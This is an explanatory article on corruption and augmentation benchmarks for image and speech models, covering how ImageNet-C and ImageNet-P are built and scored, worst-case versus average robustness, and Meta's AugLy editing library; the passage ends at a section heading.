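# Corruption and augmentation tests for vision and speech models: ImageNet-C, AugLy and SpecAugment

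## What a corruption test measures and how it differs from an attack

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "bicycle", and a speech recogniser takes a recording and returns a transcript. Developers usually report a model's accuracy on clean data, such as sharp photographs and clearly recorded speech. In everyday use, cameras shake and microphones pick up street noise. A corruption test estimates how much accuracy a model loses under this kind of damage. The tester damages the test inputs in a known way and to a known degree, keeps the correct answers unchanged, and runs the model again.

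### One photograph and one sentence

In a corruption test, the tester might add grain, like the grain a camera produces in poor light, to every photograph in a test set. The correct labels don't change, so a grainy photograph of a bicycle should still be labelled "bicycle". If the classifier labels 800 of 1,000 clean photographs correctly but only 620 of the grainy copies, the grain has reduced its accuracy by 18 percentage points.

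Speech tests work the same way. Suppose a tester adds café chatter to a recording of "the train to the coast leaves at half past nine", and the recogniser's transcript now ends in "five". The usual measure is word error rate (WER), which is the number of words inserted, deleted or substituted, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Here it is one in ten, or 10%. WER counts all word errors equally, whatever their consequences. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), a suite of 114 test conditions for speech recognisers, perturbs clean recordings, has the recogniser transcribe both versions and compares each transcript with the reference. It measures robustness as WER on the damaged speech minus WER on the clean speech.

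The tester also has to choose the severity of the damage. For noise in audio, the usual scale is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels. At 20 dB the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise, at 10 dB ten times, and at 0 dB the two are equal. Testing at only one severity can be uninformative. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), noise at 10 dB had little effect on overall WER. That suited the experiment, which used noise to probe a different behaviour, but a tester who stopped at 10 dB would learn little about how much noise a recogniser can tolerate.

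All of this assumes that the damaged picture has the same correct label as the clean one, an assumption that *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) states explicitly. Testers can check it by showing the damaged pictures to people. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), moderate noise cut the accuracy of VGG-16, a widely used image network of the time, from 89.91% to 44.02%, while human accuracy fell only from 80.50% to 75.13%. The objects were still recognizable, so most of the network's loss in accuracy reflects a weakness in the network.

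The assumption is less reliable at high severities. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), a newer image test, set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a contemporary vision model did no better than chance. Where people are guessing, a model's wrong answer is weak evidence of a defect. Corruption can also restore information that the test meant to remove. When the 2026 speech experiment blanked out a spoken number, added echo could carry some of the number's sound past the blanked stretch, so *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* treats the results with echo as weaker evidence than those with noise.

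### The kinds of damage

A perturbation is a change to an input that should leave its correct answer unchanged. A corruption is a perturbation chosen without regard to the model under test. The table groups common corruptions by cause. Most image examples come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), and most audio examples come from Shah and colleagues. The video examples and the edits that people make to pictures online come from *AugLy* (Papakipos and Bitton, 2022).

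| Cause | Image | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Gaussian, shot and impulse noise | white noise | noise on the frames |
| Optics and motion | defocus, motion blur, zoom blur, frosted glass | no direct counterpart | blurred frames |
| Weather or room | snow, frost, fog, brightness | background noise, echo, room reverberation | brightness; background noise in the soundtrack |
| Compression and processing | JPEG compression, pixelation, contrast | resampling, low-pass and high-pass filtering, clipping | pixelation, resizing |
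| Geometric or timing change | rotation, shift, elastic stretching | speed, tempo, pitch | rotation, playback speed |
| Overlays and edits | text, emoji, a social-media screenshot frame | chorus, tremolo, phaser | one video laid over another, spliced-in footage |
| Missing pieces | cropping, blacked-out rectangles | masked stretches of time or bands of frequency | cropped frames, a clip cut short |

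The borders are loose. Brightness sits with the weather because daylight changes it, but an editing program can change it just as well.

### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average. Let *f* be the classifier, let (*x*, *y*) be a picture and its correct label from the distribution *D* on which the classifier trained, and let *C* be a set of corruptions, each of which is a function *c* that turns a clean picture into a damaged one. Corruption robustness is then

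$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

(The formula printed in the paper has a misplaced bracket; this is the evident meaning.) The formula gives the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under each corruption, averaged over the corruptions. Ideally, the average would weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. Nobody knows how often fog occurs relative to JPEG damage, so a benchmark uses a list of corruptions instead, and its score holds for that list.

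For adversarial robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich give a common formulation with a minimum in place of the average:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

Here δ is a change that the attacker adds to the pixel values, ‖δ‖ₚ is a measure of its size (for *p* = ∞, the largest change to any single value), and *b* is a small budget. Read literally, the formula has the attacker pick one δ and add it to every picture. Most attacks instead tailor a new δ to each picture, and the quantity of interest is then the share of pictures that no change within the budget can spoil:

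$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every } \|\delta\|_p<b\big)$$

Ford and colleagues measure robustness to tailored attacks as the share of pictures that lie farther than some distance ε from the nearest input that the model gets wrong. They also derive a geometric link between the distance to that input and the error rate in random noise. Shah and colleagues apply both kinds of attack to speech. They compute one perturbation for each recording and, separately, a single perturbation from held-out recordings that they add to all the others.

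Unlike an attack, a corruption does not depend on the model being tested, so a corruption test can be shared as a set of files. Shah and colleagues published most of their corrupted recordings but left out the attacks, which must be generated separately for each target model.

A classifier's average and worst-case results can differ widely. Suppose someone makes 100 copies of the bicycle photograph, each with a different pattern of faint grain, and the classifier gets 99 of them right. Its average on that photograph is 99%, but an attacker needs only the one misclassified copy. If the grain on that copy fits within the budget, the photograph counts as a failure despite the 99 successes. If every photograph in the test set behaves this way, the classifier's corruption robustness is 99% and its adversarial robustness is zero.

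Real networks come close to this. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. With faint random noise added, the network labelled an average of 97.64% of the noisy copies correctly. For 89.82% of the pictures, it labelled at least 99 in 100 noisy copies correctly. Under the strongest attacks, its accuracy was 0.0%. The first two figures leave out pictures that the network got wrong without noise, while the last covers the whole test set, but adjusting for this would not close the gap.

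*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) made a tighter comparison because it held the set of allowed changes fixed and varied only how they were chosen. The changes were rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the picture. The comparison used a ResNet-50, a larger relative of the ResNet-18, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

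| How the rotation and shift were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No change | 75.96% |
| One at random | 63.39% |
| The worst of 10 random ones | 47.83% |
| The worst on a grid of 775 combinations | 31.42% |

The changes in the last row are no stranger than those the second row allows; the chooser only got more tries. For most pictures, as in the bicycle example, only a few of the grid's combinations caused an error, but for a sizeable minority, a fifth or more of them did.

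In the same experiment, Engstrom and colleagues also ran a gradient attack, which uses the model's internals to work out which way to turn or shift the picture. It left accuracy at 63.12%, about the same as turning and shifting the picture at random. This was twice the accuracy on the grid, so relying on the gradient attack alone would have overstated the network's robustness. Testing more pictures makes a corruption test's estimate more precise, but an attack gives only an upper limit on adversarial robustness, because a better search may find failures that the first one missed.

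Whether the average or the worst case matters more depends largely on who picks the input. Zhang and colleagues argue that many applications only need to keep the risk of error below an acceptable level, and for these an average over random perturbations is more useful. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) gives examples of disturbances that nobody chooses, such as constant vibration or temperature drift, which affect every picture from a camera alike. Engstrom and colleagues, however, point out that ten random tries were enough to do serious damage, so the worst case is a concern even without a dedicated attacker. Many cases also fall between random disturbance and deliberate attack. Papakipos and Bitton warn that a user may get a harmful picture past an automatic filter by putting an emoji on it. One emoji placed without any knowledge of the filter is a corruption, but a user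 who tries one edit after another until the picture gets through is searching by hand for the worst case.

### The same operation in training and in testing

Developers also add noise to pictures as a form of augmentation, which means altering existing examples to get more training data and make the model less dependent on details that do not matter. They can use the same code as a tester. During training, however, the model is adjusted to give the correct label for the altered picture, while in a test the model stays unchanged and the tester counts its errors.

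ImageNet-C, AugLy and SpecAugment are different kinds of tool. ImageNet-C is a fixed test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption, at five severities each, to ImageNet's validation photographs, so everyone who downloads it tests on the same damaged pictures. AugLy is a software library from Meta with over 100 operations for images, audio, video and text, intended for both training and testing. Users choose the operations and their strength, so two scores obtained with AugLy are comparable only if those choices match. SpecAugment (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2019) is a training method for speech recognisers. It alters the log mel spectrogram, a picture of sound with time on one axis and perceptually spaced frequency bands on the other, by stretching it slightly along the time axis and blanking out blocks of time and frequency. The paper presents it only as a training method,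 so anyone who uses the masks for testing has to decide how much to hide and how to score the result.

Training on a corruption changes what a test with that corruption shows. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), networks trained on images with uniform noise outdid people at recognising objects in uniform noise. Networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. The first networks had become skilled at one kind of noise, but their result alone could be mistaken for robustness to noise in general. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions and ask researchers who do so to say it clearly. They do permit ordinary cropping and mirroring, and other distortions such as uniform noise. That line is a little arbitrary, because uniform noise is similar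 to the Gaussian noise in the test.

Training a model on the same types of corruption used to test it is sometimes sensible. A company that makes dashboard cameras knows they will be used in rain, so it has good reason to train its model on pictures of rain and test it on new ones. The score measures how well the model handles rain, but it is poor evidence of how well the model handles dust.

Higher average accuracy does not reliably bring higher worst-case accuracy. When Engstrom and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to the training of their ImageNet network, accuracy on random changes rose from 63.39% to 68.60%, but accuracy on the worst case from a grid of rotations and shifts rose only from 31.42% to 32.90%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by ten points. On CIFAR-10, the same training raised worst-case accuracy from 2.80% to 58.90%, so the size of the benefit depends heavily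 on the data.

When models are trained on huge collections of web images, the types of corruption in the training and test data can overlap unintentionally. Li and colleagues searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found images with similar blur, noise and compression damage. They therefore built their own test from distortions that are unlikely to appear on the web, such as a photograph rebuilt as a mosaic of other photographs. A web-trained model may do well on ImageNet-C because it can handle unfamiliar damage or because its training data included similar damage, and the score alone can't distinguish between the two.

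## How ImageNet-C was built and how it is scored

Hendrycks and Dietterich sort the 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital. Each type has five severity levels, so the benchmark contains 75 corrupted copies of ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. Each severity level contains 750,000 images according to *MoETTA* (2025), a paper on models that adapt to the images they receive in use, so the whole benchmark has 3.75 million.

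Most of the corruptions are partly random, so no two photographs get the same fog, for example, and rerunning the code would produce slightly different pictures each time. According to the ImageNet-C instructions, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, testers should download the finished JPEG files instead of generating their own, although saving the pictures as JPEGs adds a little compression damage to all of them.

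### How the code damages a picture

The settings in this part come from YAMLE, a software library that includes an adaptation of the original ImageNet-C code. YAMLE's developers rewrote the motion blur, so that corruption may differ slightly from the original. The settings for Gaussian noise, impulse noise, defocus blur, frost and JPEG compression match those that *Spiking Neural Networks for Frame-based and Event-based Single Object Localization* (2022) lists from the original code. In the formulas, *x* is the brightness of one colour (red, green or blue) at one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and "clip" means that results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1.

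Gaussian noise imitates a camera in poor light. For every value, the code draws a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation *c* and adds it:

$$\tilde{x}=\mathrm{clip}(x+\varepsilon),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,c^2)$$

At severity 1, *c* is 0.08 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 20 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. At severity 5, it is 0.38, or 97 steps, and almost a fifth of mid-grey values fall outside the 0-to-1 range and are clipped to 0 or 1.

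Shot noise arises because light comes in separate photons. If a fully bright pixel collects *c* photons on average, a pixel of brightness *x* collects *cx* on average, and the actual count *k* varies around that number:

$$\tilde{x}=\mathrm{clip}(k/c),\qquad k\sim\mathrm{Poisson}(cx)$$

Before clipping, the result has a standard deviation of √(*x*/*c*), so bright areas get more noise than dark ones, and pure black gets none. A smaller *c* simulates fewer photons and makes the image noisier. At severity 5, *c* is 3, so each value after clipping can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1.

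Impulse noise imitates bit errors by replacing a share *c* of the values with one of the two extremes:

$$\tilde{x}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } c/2\\ 1 & \text{with probability } c/2\\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The code makes this draw separately for red, green and blue, which produces coloured specks. At severity 5 it replaces 27% of the colour values, so 61% of pixels have at least one of their three values replaced.

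Blur spreads each pixel's light over its neighbours. The standard operation for this is a convolution, in which every new value is a weighted average of the values around it:

$$\tilde{x}(u,v)=\sum_{i,j}k(i,j)\,x(u-i,\,v-j),\qquad \sum_{i,j}k(i,j)=1$$

The kernel *k*, a grid of weights, determines the type of blur. For defocus blur, the kernel is a disc with roughly equal weights. Its radius grows from 3 to 10 pixels, and the largest disc spans nearly a tenth of the width of a 224-pixel-wide image. For motion blur, the weights lie along a line at a random angle.

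Frosted-glass blur and zoom blur need more than one kernel. For frosted glass, the code blurs the image slightly, swaps pixels with others up to four pixels away and blurs it again. For zoom blur, it averages the image with copies enlarged by up to 10% at severity 1 and up to 30% at severity 5, which keeps the centre fairly sharp but smears the edges outwards.

The weather effects are overlays. To make snow, the code scatters random specks, enlarges them, discards the faint ones and smears the rest along a slanting line. It then whitens the photograph and adds the specks. Frost is a weighted sum of the photograph and a picture of ice crystals. Fog needs a random cloud pattern *F*, which the code builds by filling a grid with averages of neighbouring points plus ever smaller random amounts. If *a* is the strength of the fog and *m* is the brightest value in the photograph, then

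$$\tilde{x}=\mathrm{clip}\!\left((x+aF)\,\frac{m}{m+a}\right)$$

For a photograph whose brightest value is 1, the fog reduces the photograph's own contrast to 40% at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5. The brightness corruption, also in the weather group, adds a constant to every pixel's brightness.

In the digital group, the contrast corruption pulls every value towards the average μ of its colour:

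$$\tilde{x}=\mathrm{clip}\big(\mu+c\,(x-\mu)\big)$$

At severity 5, *c* is 0.05, which reduces the 256 possible brightness levels to about 13. Pixelation shrinks the picture and enlarges it again in blocks, and JPEG compression saves it at a low quality setting. Elastic transformation skews the picture, then shifts its pixels in a smooth random pattern.

| Corruption | Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
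|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise | photons at full brightness | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Impulse noise | share of values replaced | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |
| Defocus blur | radius in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Motion blur | spread along the line, in pixels | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Frost | ice picture's share of the total weight | 29% | 43% | 50% | 52% | 56% |
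| Fog | strength *a* | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Brightness | amount added | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Contrast | share of contrast kept | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Pixelation | width after shrinking | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| JPEG | quality setting | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

The brightness corruption only brightens images and the contrast corruption only reduces contrast, so scores on them are weak evidence of how accurately a model classifies pictures taken at dusk or in harsh sunlight. At severities 1 and 2, elastic transformation mainly skews the whole picture, moving anchor points by up to a tenth and a fifth of its width respectively. From severity 3, the skew almost disappears and fine ripples become the main distortion.

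### How the severities were chosen

Hendrycks and Dietterich don't explain how they chose these settings. They write that the corruptions range "from negligible to pulverizing" and report no check on whether people can still recognise the objects.

How much a given severity level hurts a model depends on the corruption. AlexNet, the 2012 network used as the benchmark's baseline, mislabels an average of 56.5% of images across the five levels of brightness and 92.3% across those of impulse noise. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and found that Gaussian noise noticeably hurt it from severity 3, but shot noise only from severity 4.

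*SwordBench* also leaves severity 5 out of its experiments, because the damage often hides the object. The official scores include severity 5 for every corruption, so they may count errors on pictures in which nobody could name the object. A tester learns nothing about the model from such errors. *ConwayNet* (2026) instead extended the three noise types to nine levels. At the top level, the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 1.20, which is larger than the entire brightness scale. Such a level may be useful for finding the point where a network fails completely, but it is hard to regard as a test of recognition.

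Hendrycks and Dietterich did not measure how often each corruption occurs, and all 15 types count equally in the score. Noise makes up a fifth of the score, and each of the other three groups makes up four fifteenths. Blur from frosted glass counts as much as JPEG compression, although JPEGs are far more common than photographs taken through frosted glass. A company that knows how often its own cameras encounter each corruption can get a more useful score by weighting the 15 separate results accordingly.

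### Four corruptions for tuning

Developers of a new training method have to choose between versions of it, and if they choose by the benchmark score, they gradually fit the method to the benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for this purpose, one for each group:

- Speckle noise is Gaussian noise multiplied by the brightness of the pixel, so it is strongest in bright areas.
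- Gaussian blur uses a kernel with weights that fade with distance from the centre.
- Spatter puts water drops on the lens at severities 1 to 3 and mud at severities 4 and 5.
- Saturate drains the colour at severities 1 and 2 and exaggerates it at severities 3 to 5.

A developer can tune on the four extra corruptions and run the 15 test corruptions at the end. The two sets are not fully separate, because speckle noise is closely related to the test set's noise types and Gaussian blur looks much like its defocus blur. Tuning a method on the extras therefore indirectly tunes it for some of the test corruptions.

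The rule against training on the 15 test corruptions has softened. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, the earlier version of the paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) wrote that a network should not train on any of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity. The 2019 version only discourages it.

The official ImageNet-C score leaves out the four extra corruptions, so an average over all 19 isn't comparable with the official average over 15. But *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a package on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, offers all 19 through one command, and *SwordBench* describes ImageNet-C as having 19.

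### From error rates to the mean Corruption Error

The simplest score would be the average error over all 75 versions. Its drawback is that corruptions differ in difficulty, and the hard ones would account for most of the errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compare each model with AlexNet, corruption by corruption. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of pictures that model *f* mislabels under corruption *c* at severity *s*. The Corruption Error (CE) is

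$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Averaging this over the 15 corruptions gives the mean Corruption Error (mCE):

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^f_c$$

Authors usually report both as percentages. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. Any other network could replace AlexNet as the baseline. If the baseline got every image wrong, the mCE would equal the tested model's average error.

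A low mCE can come from two sources. The model may lose little accuracy when the picture gets worse, or it may have been very accurate to begin with. To isolate the loss, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each model's error on clean pictures:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

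The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE. (The printed formula lacks the inner brackets, so it could also mean a single subtraction of the clean error. The published results fit only a subtraction at every severity.)

An invented example shows how the two scores can diverge. Suppose a model mislabels 24% of clean pictures and the baseline mislabels 43.5%. Under one corruption their errors, in per cent, are:

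| Severity | Model's error | Baseline's error | Model's increase over clean | Baseline's increase over clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 6 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 40 | 70 | 16 | 26.5 |
| 3 | 50 | 80 | 26 | 36.5 |
| 4 | 65 | 88 | 41 | 44.5 |
| 5 | 80 | 94 | 56 | 50.5 |
| Sum | 265 | 392 | 145 | 174.5 |

The Corruption Error is 265/392, or 67.6%, and the relative Corruption Error is 145/174.5, or 83.1%. The model makes about a third fewer errors than the baseline on corrupted images, but its drop in accuracy is only about a sixth smaller, because much of its advantage was already present on clean images. At severity 5 it loses more accuracy than the baseline, which started with lower accuracy.

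Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives more weight to corruptions that are easier for AlexNet. One more percentage point of average error raises the Corruption Error by 1.8 points on brightness, an easy corruption, but by only 1.1 on impulse noise. The imbalance is larger in the relative score, at 7.7 points against 2.0, because that score divides by the accuracy AlexNet loses to each corruption, which is just 13 points for brightness.

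In the 2019 comparison, a single corruption type greatly raised the relative mCE of SqueezeNet, a compact network. JPEG compression lowered AlexNet's accuracy by about 17 points and SqueezeNet's by almost 40, which gave SqueezeNet a relative Corruption Error of 229 for JPEG. That result accounts for nearly half of the amount by which SqueezeNet's relative mCE of 117.9 exceeds AlexNet's. A tester who reports mCE or relative mCE should also report the 15 separate values.

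### What the 2019 results showed

Hendrycks and Dietterich scored a series of networks that had trained only on clean ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
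| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but the relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0. When the published figures are converted to accuracy, AlexNet labels 56.5% of clean pictures correctly and about 21% of corrupted ones, a loss of 35 points. ResNet-50 goes from 76.1% to about 39%, a loss of 37 points. ResNet-50 therefore improves on AlexNet by roughly the same amount on corrupted pictures as on clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that greater accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE, and that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed.

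This conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. Measuring the proportion of clean accuracy kept would show an improvement, from 37% for AlexNet to 51% for ResNet-50. Both measures are valid, but subtraction puts accurate models at a disadvantage because they have more points to lose (up to 76 for ResNet-50, compared with 56.5 for AlexNet). Even by the proportional measure, ResNet-50 was far from robust. Its mCE would have been about 31 if corruption had not affected it.

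The finding also covers only the networks up to ResNet. DenseNet and ResNeXt, which combine more of the information from their earlier layers or parallel paths, had relative scores below 100. DenseNet-121 is the clearest case, because it makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean pictures but has a lower mCE. Larger networks also did better, as the two ResNeXt rows show. Shrinking a network made its score worse. A heavily pruned version of CondenseNet, a network for mobile devices, scored 84.6, compared with 80.8 for a less pruned one.

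Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried to make ResNet-50 more robust, with mixed success. Evening out local contrast with software and training for five more rounds on the processed pictures lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 74.5. Adding painting-like versions of the training photographs, so that the network could rely less on texture, lowered it to 69.3. Running noise-removal software on every picture before classification raised the mCE to 82.1. The software probably removed fine detail even from pictures without noise, so the network lost more on the other corruptions than it gained on noise.

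### Later scores

The authors kept a leaderboard for ResNet-50 networks trained on the standard ImageNet data. In the copy at Ecosyste.ms, the best mCE is 53.6, for a combination of two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix. That network's clean error is 24.2%, slightly higher than the 23.85% of an ordinary ResNet-50. Its lower mCE therefore cannot come from better accuracy on clean pictures. Assemble-ResNet50, in second place, has an mCE of 56.5 and a clean error of only 17.9%, so part of its advantage over an ordinary ResNet-50 does come from clean accuracy.

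These scores are historical, since the authors' repository was last updated in August 2022. The leaderboard covers only ResNet-50 networks, though larger networks can do better. Small differences in the table mean little. One group's ResNet-50 had an mCE of 80.6 before they applied their method, compared with the usual 76.7, so their final score of 74.3 understates the method's improvement. The authors also note that some methods help with certain corruptions and hurt with others, and that a few are exceptional only against noise.

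### ImageNet-P: whether the answer stays the same

ImageNet-C uses damage that people would notice at once, while its companion set, ImageNet-P, uses changes so slight that consecutive frames look almost the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich turned each validation photograph into sequences of just over 30 frames, using ten types of change. In one type, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. In others it rotates, tilts, changes size, brightens or gathers snow. The sequences measure how consistent a network's answers are, since a network that recognises a bicycle in one frame should also recognise it in the next.

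The flip probability is the share of steps at which the answer changes. For *m* sequences of *n* frames each,

$$\mathrm{FP}^f_p=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big(f\big(x^{(i)}_j\big)\neq f\big(x^{(i)}_{j-1}\big)\Big)$$

where the symbol **1** counts 1 for a change and 0 otherwise. If a network's answers to four frames are "bicycle", "bicycle", "motorbike" and "bicycle", it flips at two of three steps, and its flip probability is 67%. For Gaussian and shot noise, where each frame carries fresh noise and doesn't build on the one before, the comparison is with the clean first frame.

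ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6% on the sequences in which the picture changes size. This means its answer changed between four and five times over 30 steps, though the images were not designed to fool it. The flip rate is this probability divided by AlexNet's for the same sequences, 23.53%, which gives 66% for ResNet-18. The mean flip rate, averaged over the ten types of sequence, was 72.8 for ResNet-18 and 58.0 for ResNet-50. AugMix later lowered a ResNet-50's mean flip rate to 37.4, according to the leaderboard at Ecosyste.ms.

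The flip rate is useful only alongside an accuracy figure, because a network can have a low flip rate and still be inaccurate. For example, a network that labels every image "bicycle" has a flip rate of zero. A flip can also be a correction, when the prediction changes from a wrong label to the right one.

The two benchmarks can rank networks differently. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a better mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8). Hendrycks and Dietterich also report that batch normalization, a technique that keeps a network's internal values in a steady range, made VGG-19 less robust to the small changes in ImageNet-P. Their tables support this only in part. The mean flip rate improved slightly, from 66.9 to 65.1, but their second measure, which tracks how much the order of the network's five most likely labels changes from frame to frame, worsened from 78.6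 to 80.5. Because the two measures moved in opposite directions, the result is weak evidence either way. The paper's most surprising gain on a smaller version of ImageNet-P came from adversarial logit pairing, a defence against deliberate attacks.

### Descendants of ImageNet-C

Running a network on 3.75 million pictures takes time, so the authors also released smaller editions, including CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide. The corruptions have the same names as in ImageNet-C, but the code in YAMLE uses much gentler settings for pictures of this size. Gaussian noise at severity 5 has a standard deviation of 0.10, which falls between severities 1 and 2 in ImageNet-C. The harshest JPEG setting is quality 40, while the mildest in ImageNet-C is 25. Gentler settings make sense for small pictures, where an object covers few pixels and each one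 matters more, but they mean that severity levels are not comparable between the two suites.

In the 2018 version of their paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that results on corrupted 32-pixel pictures did not predict robustness on larger ones. The 2019 version offers CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted 32-pixel pictures, without repeating the warning. A method that succeeds on CIFAR-10-C may still fail on full-sized pictures, so developers should test it on those before claiming that it makes networks robust.

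MNIST-C does the same for handwritten digits. It began with 31 candidate corruptions, including zigzag lines drawn across the digit, and adapted several others from ImageNet-C. It set the severity of each corruption to lower the models' accuracy but preserve the content of the picture. This rule is more explicit than ImageNet-C's, but it ties the test's difficulty to the models available when it was made.

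In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues applied the corruptions to object detection, where a model has to draw a box around each object as well as name it. According to the PyPI description of their software, the corruptions are for testing networks on unseen corruptions, not for augmenting training data. Elastic transformation, one of the 15 corruptions, moves the object, so the original box may no longer fit. The tester then has to move the box too or accept some error in the reference boxes.

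*Spiking Neural Networks for Frame-based and Event-based Single Object Localization*, where the task is also to draw a box, avoids the difficulty by using five corruptions that leave the object in place. It then applies the idea to event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. It uses the severity values of impulse noise to set the share of pixels that fire constantly, and those of Gaussian noise to set the rate of stray signals. These values measure different physical quantities on event cameras than on photographs, so a drop in performance at severity 3 on one cannot be compared with a drop at severity 3 on the other.

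Kar and colleagues introduced 3D Common Corruptions in 2022 to make ImageNet-C's effects more realistic. ImageNet-C's code has no information about distance, so its fog can be as thick over a dog in the foreground as over the hills behind it. 3D Common Corruptions uses the three-dimensional layout of the scene, so fog can thicken with distance and a blurred background can sit behind a sharp subject. In May 2022, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues added the suite to the ImageNet corruption ranking in *RobustBench*, their public collection of robustness leaderboards.

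## Testing against edits that people make online: AugLy

The ImageNet-C corruptions imitate what cameras, weather and file formats do to a picture. People also edit pictures before they share them. They crop a photograph, write a caption across it or screenshot a post that contains it, so the original may fill only a corner of the new image. AugLy, which Papakipos and Bitton released at Meta in June 2021, imitates these edits so that testers can measure how well a model performs on the edited images.

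Social-media companies need this kind of test because they rely on software to recognise copies. *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias et al., 2021) describes the system at Facebook. Once a moderator has judged a picture, software looks for other copies so that nobody has to judge them again. It checks billions of uploads a day against a database of hundreds of millions of images. If a caption or a crop prevents a match, the banned picture goes back online.

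### What the library contains

In 2022, Papakipos and Bitton counted AugLy's operations as 34 for images, 20 for audio, 43 for video and 16 for text.

AugLy's image part has ordinary operations such as blur, rotation and JPEG compression, but its overlays are the reason to choose it. They put text, an emoji, stripes or a second picture on top of the photograph. The meme operation adds a band with a caption, and the screenshot operation places the photograph inside a mock social-media feed. Bitton and Papakipos explain on the library's PyPI page that a designer at Facebook drew the feed templates to resemble Facebook and Instagram.

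The video part applies similar edits to clips and can also splice one clip into another or change the soundtrack at the same time. The audio part adds background noise and reverberation and changes pitch or speed. Many of the text operations insert punctuation or invisible characters into a word, or replace letters with lookalikes, so that people can still read the word but a filter may miss it.

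An edit that is harmless for one task can change the correct answer in another. For example, AugLy can swap gendered words, which lets a tester check whether a model treats men and women differently. If the task is to work out whom "she" refers to, the swap may change the correct answer, and the tester then has to update the reference answer.

Testers can chain edits. An example in AugLy's *Image* guide blurs a picture, changes its colours and then applies one overlay chosen at random from a screenshot, an emoji and a caption. Testers can also give each edit a probability, so that it affects only some pictures. Random choices make a test hard to repeat, so it is best to save the edited files and give every model the same ones.

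AugLy can also record each edit it makes and the edit's intensity. It calculates intensity from the edit's settings without using a model, so a blur and a crop with the same intensity may differ greatly in difficulty. For object detection, AugLy's image functions accept bounding boxes, so the reference boxes can move with the objects.

### One test from clean file to accuracy

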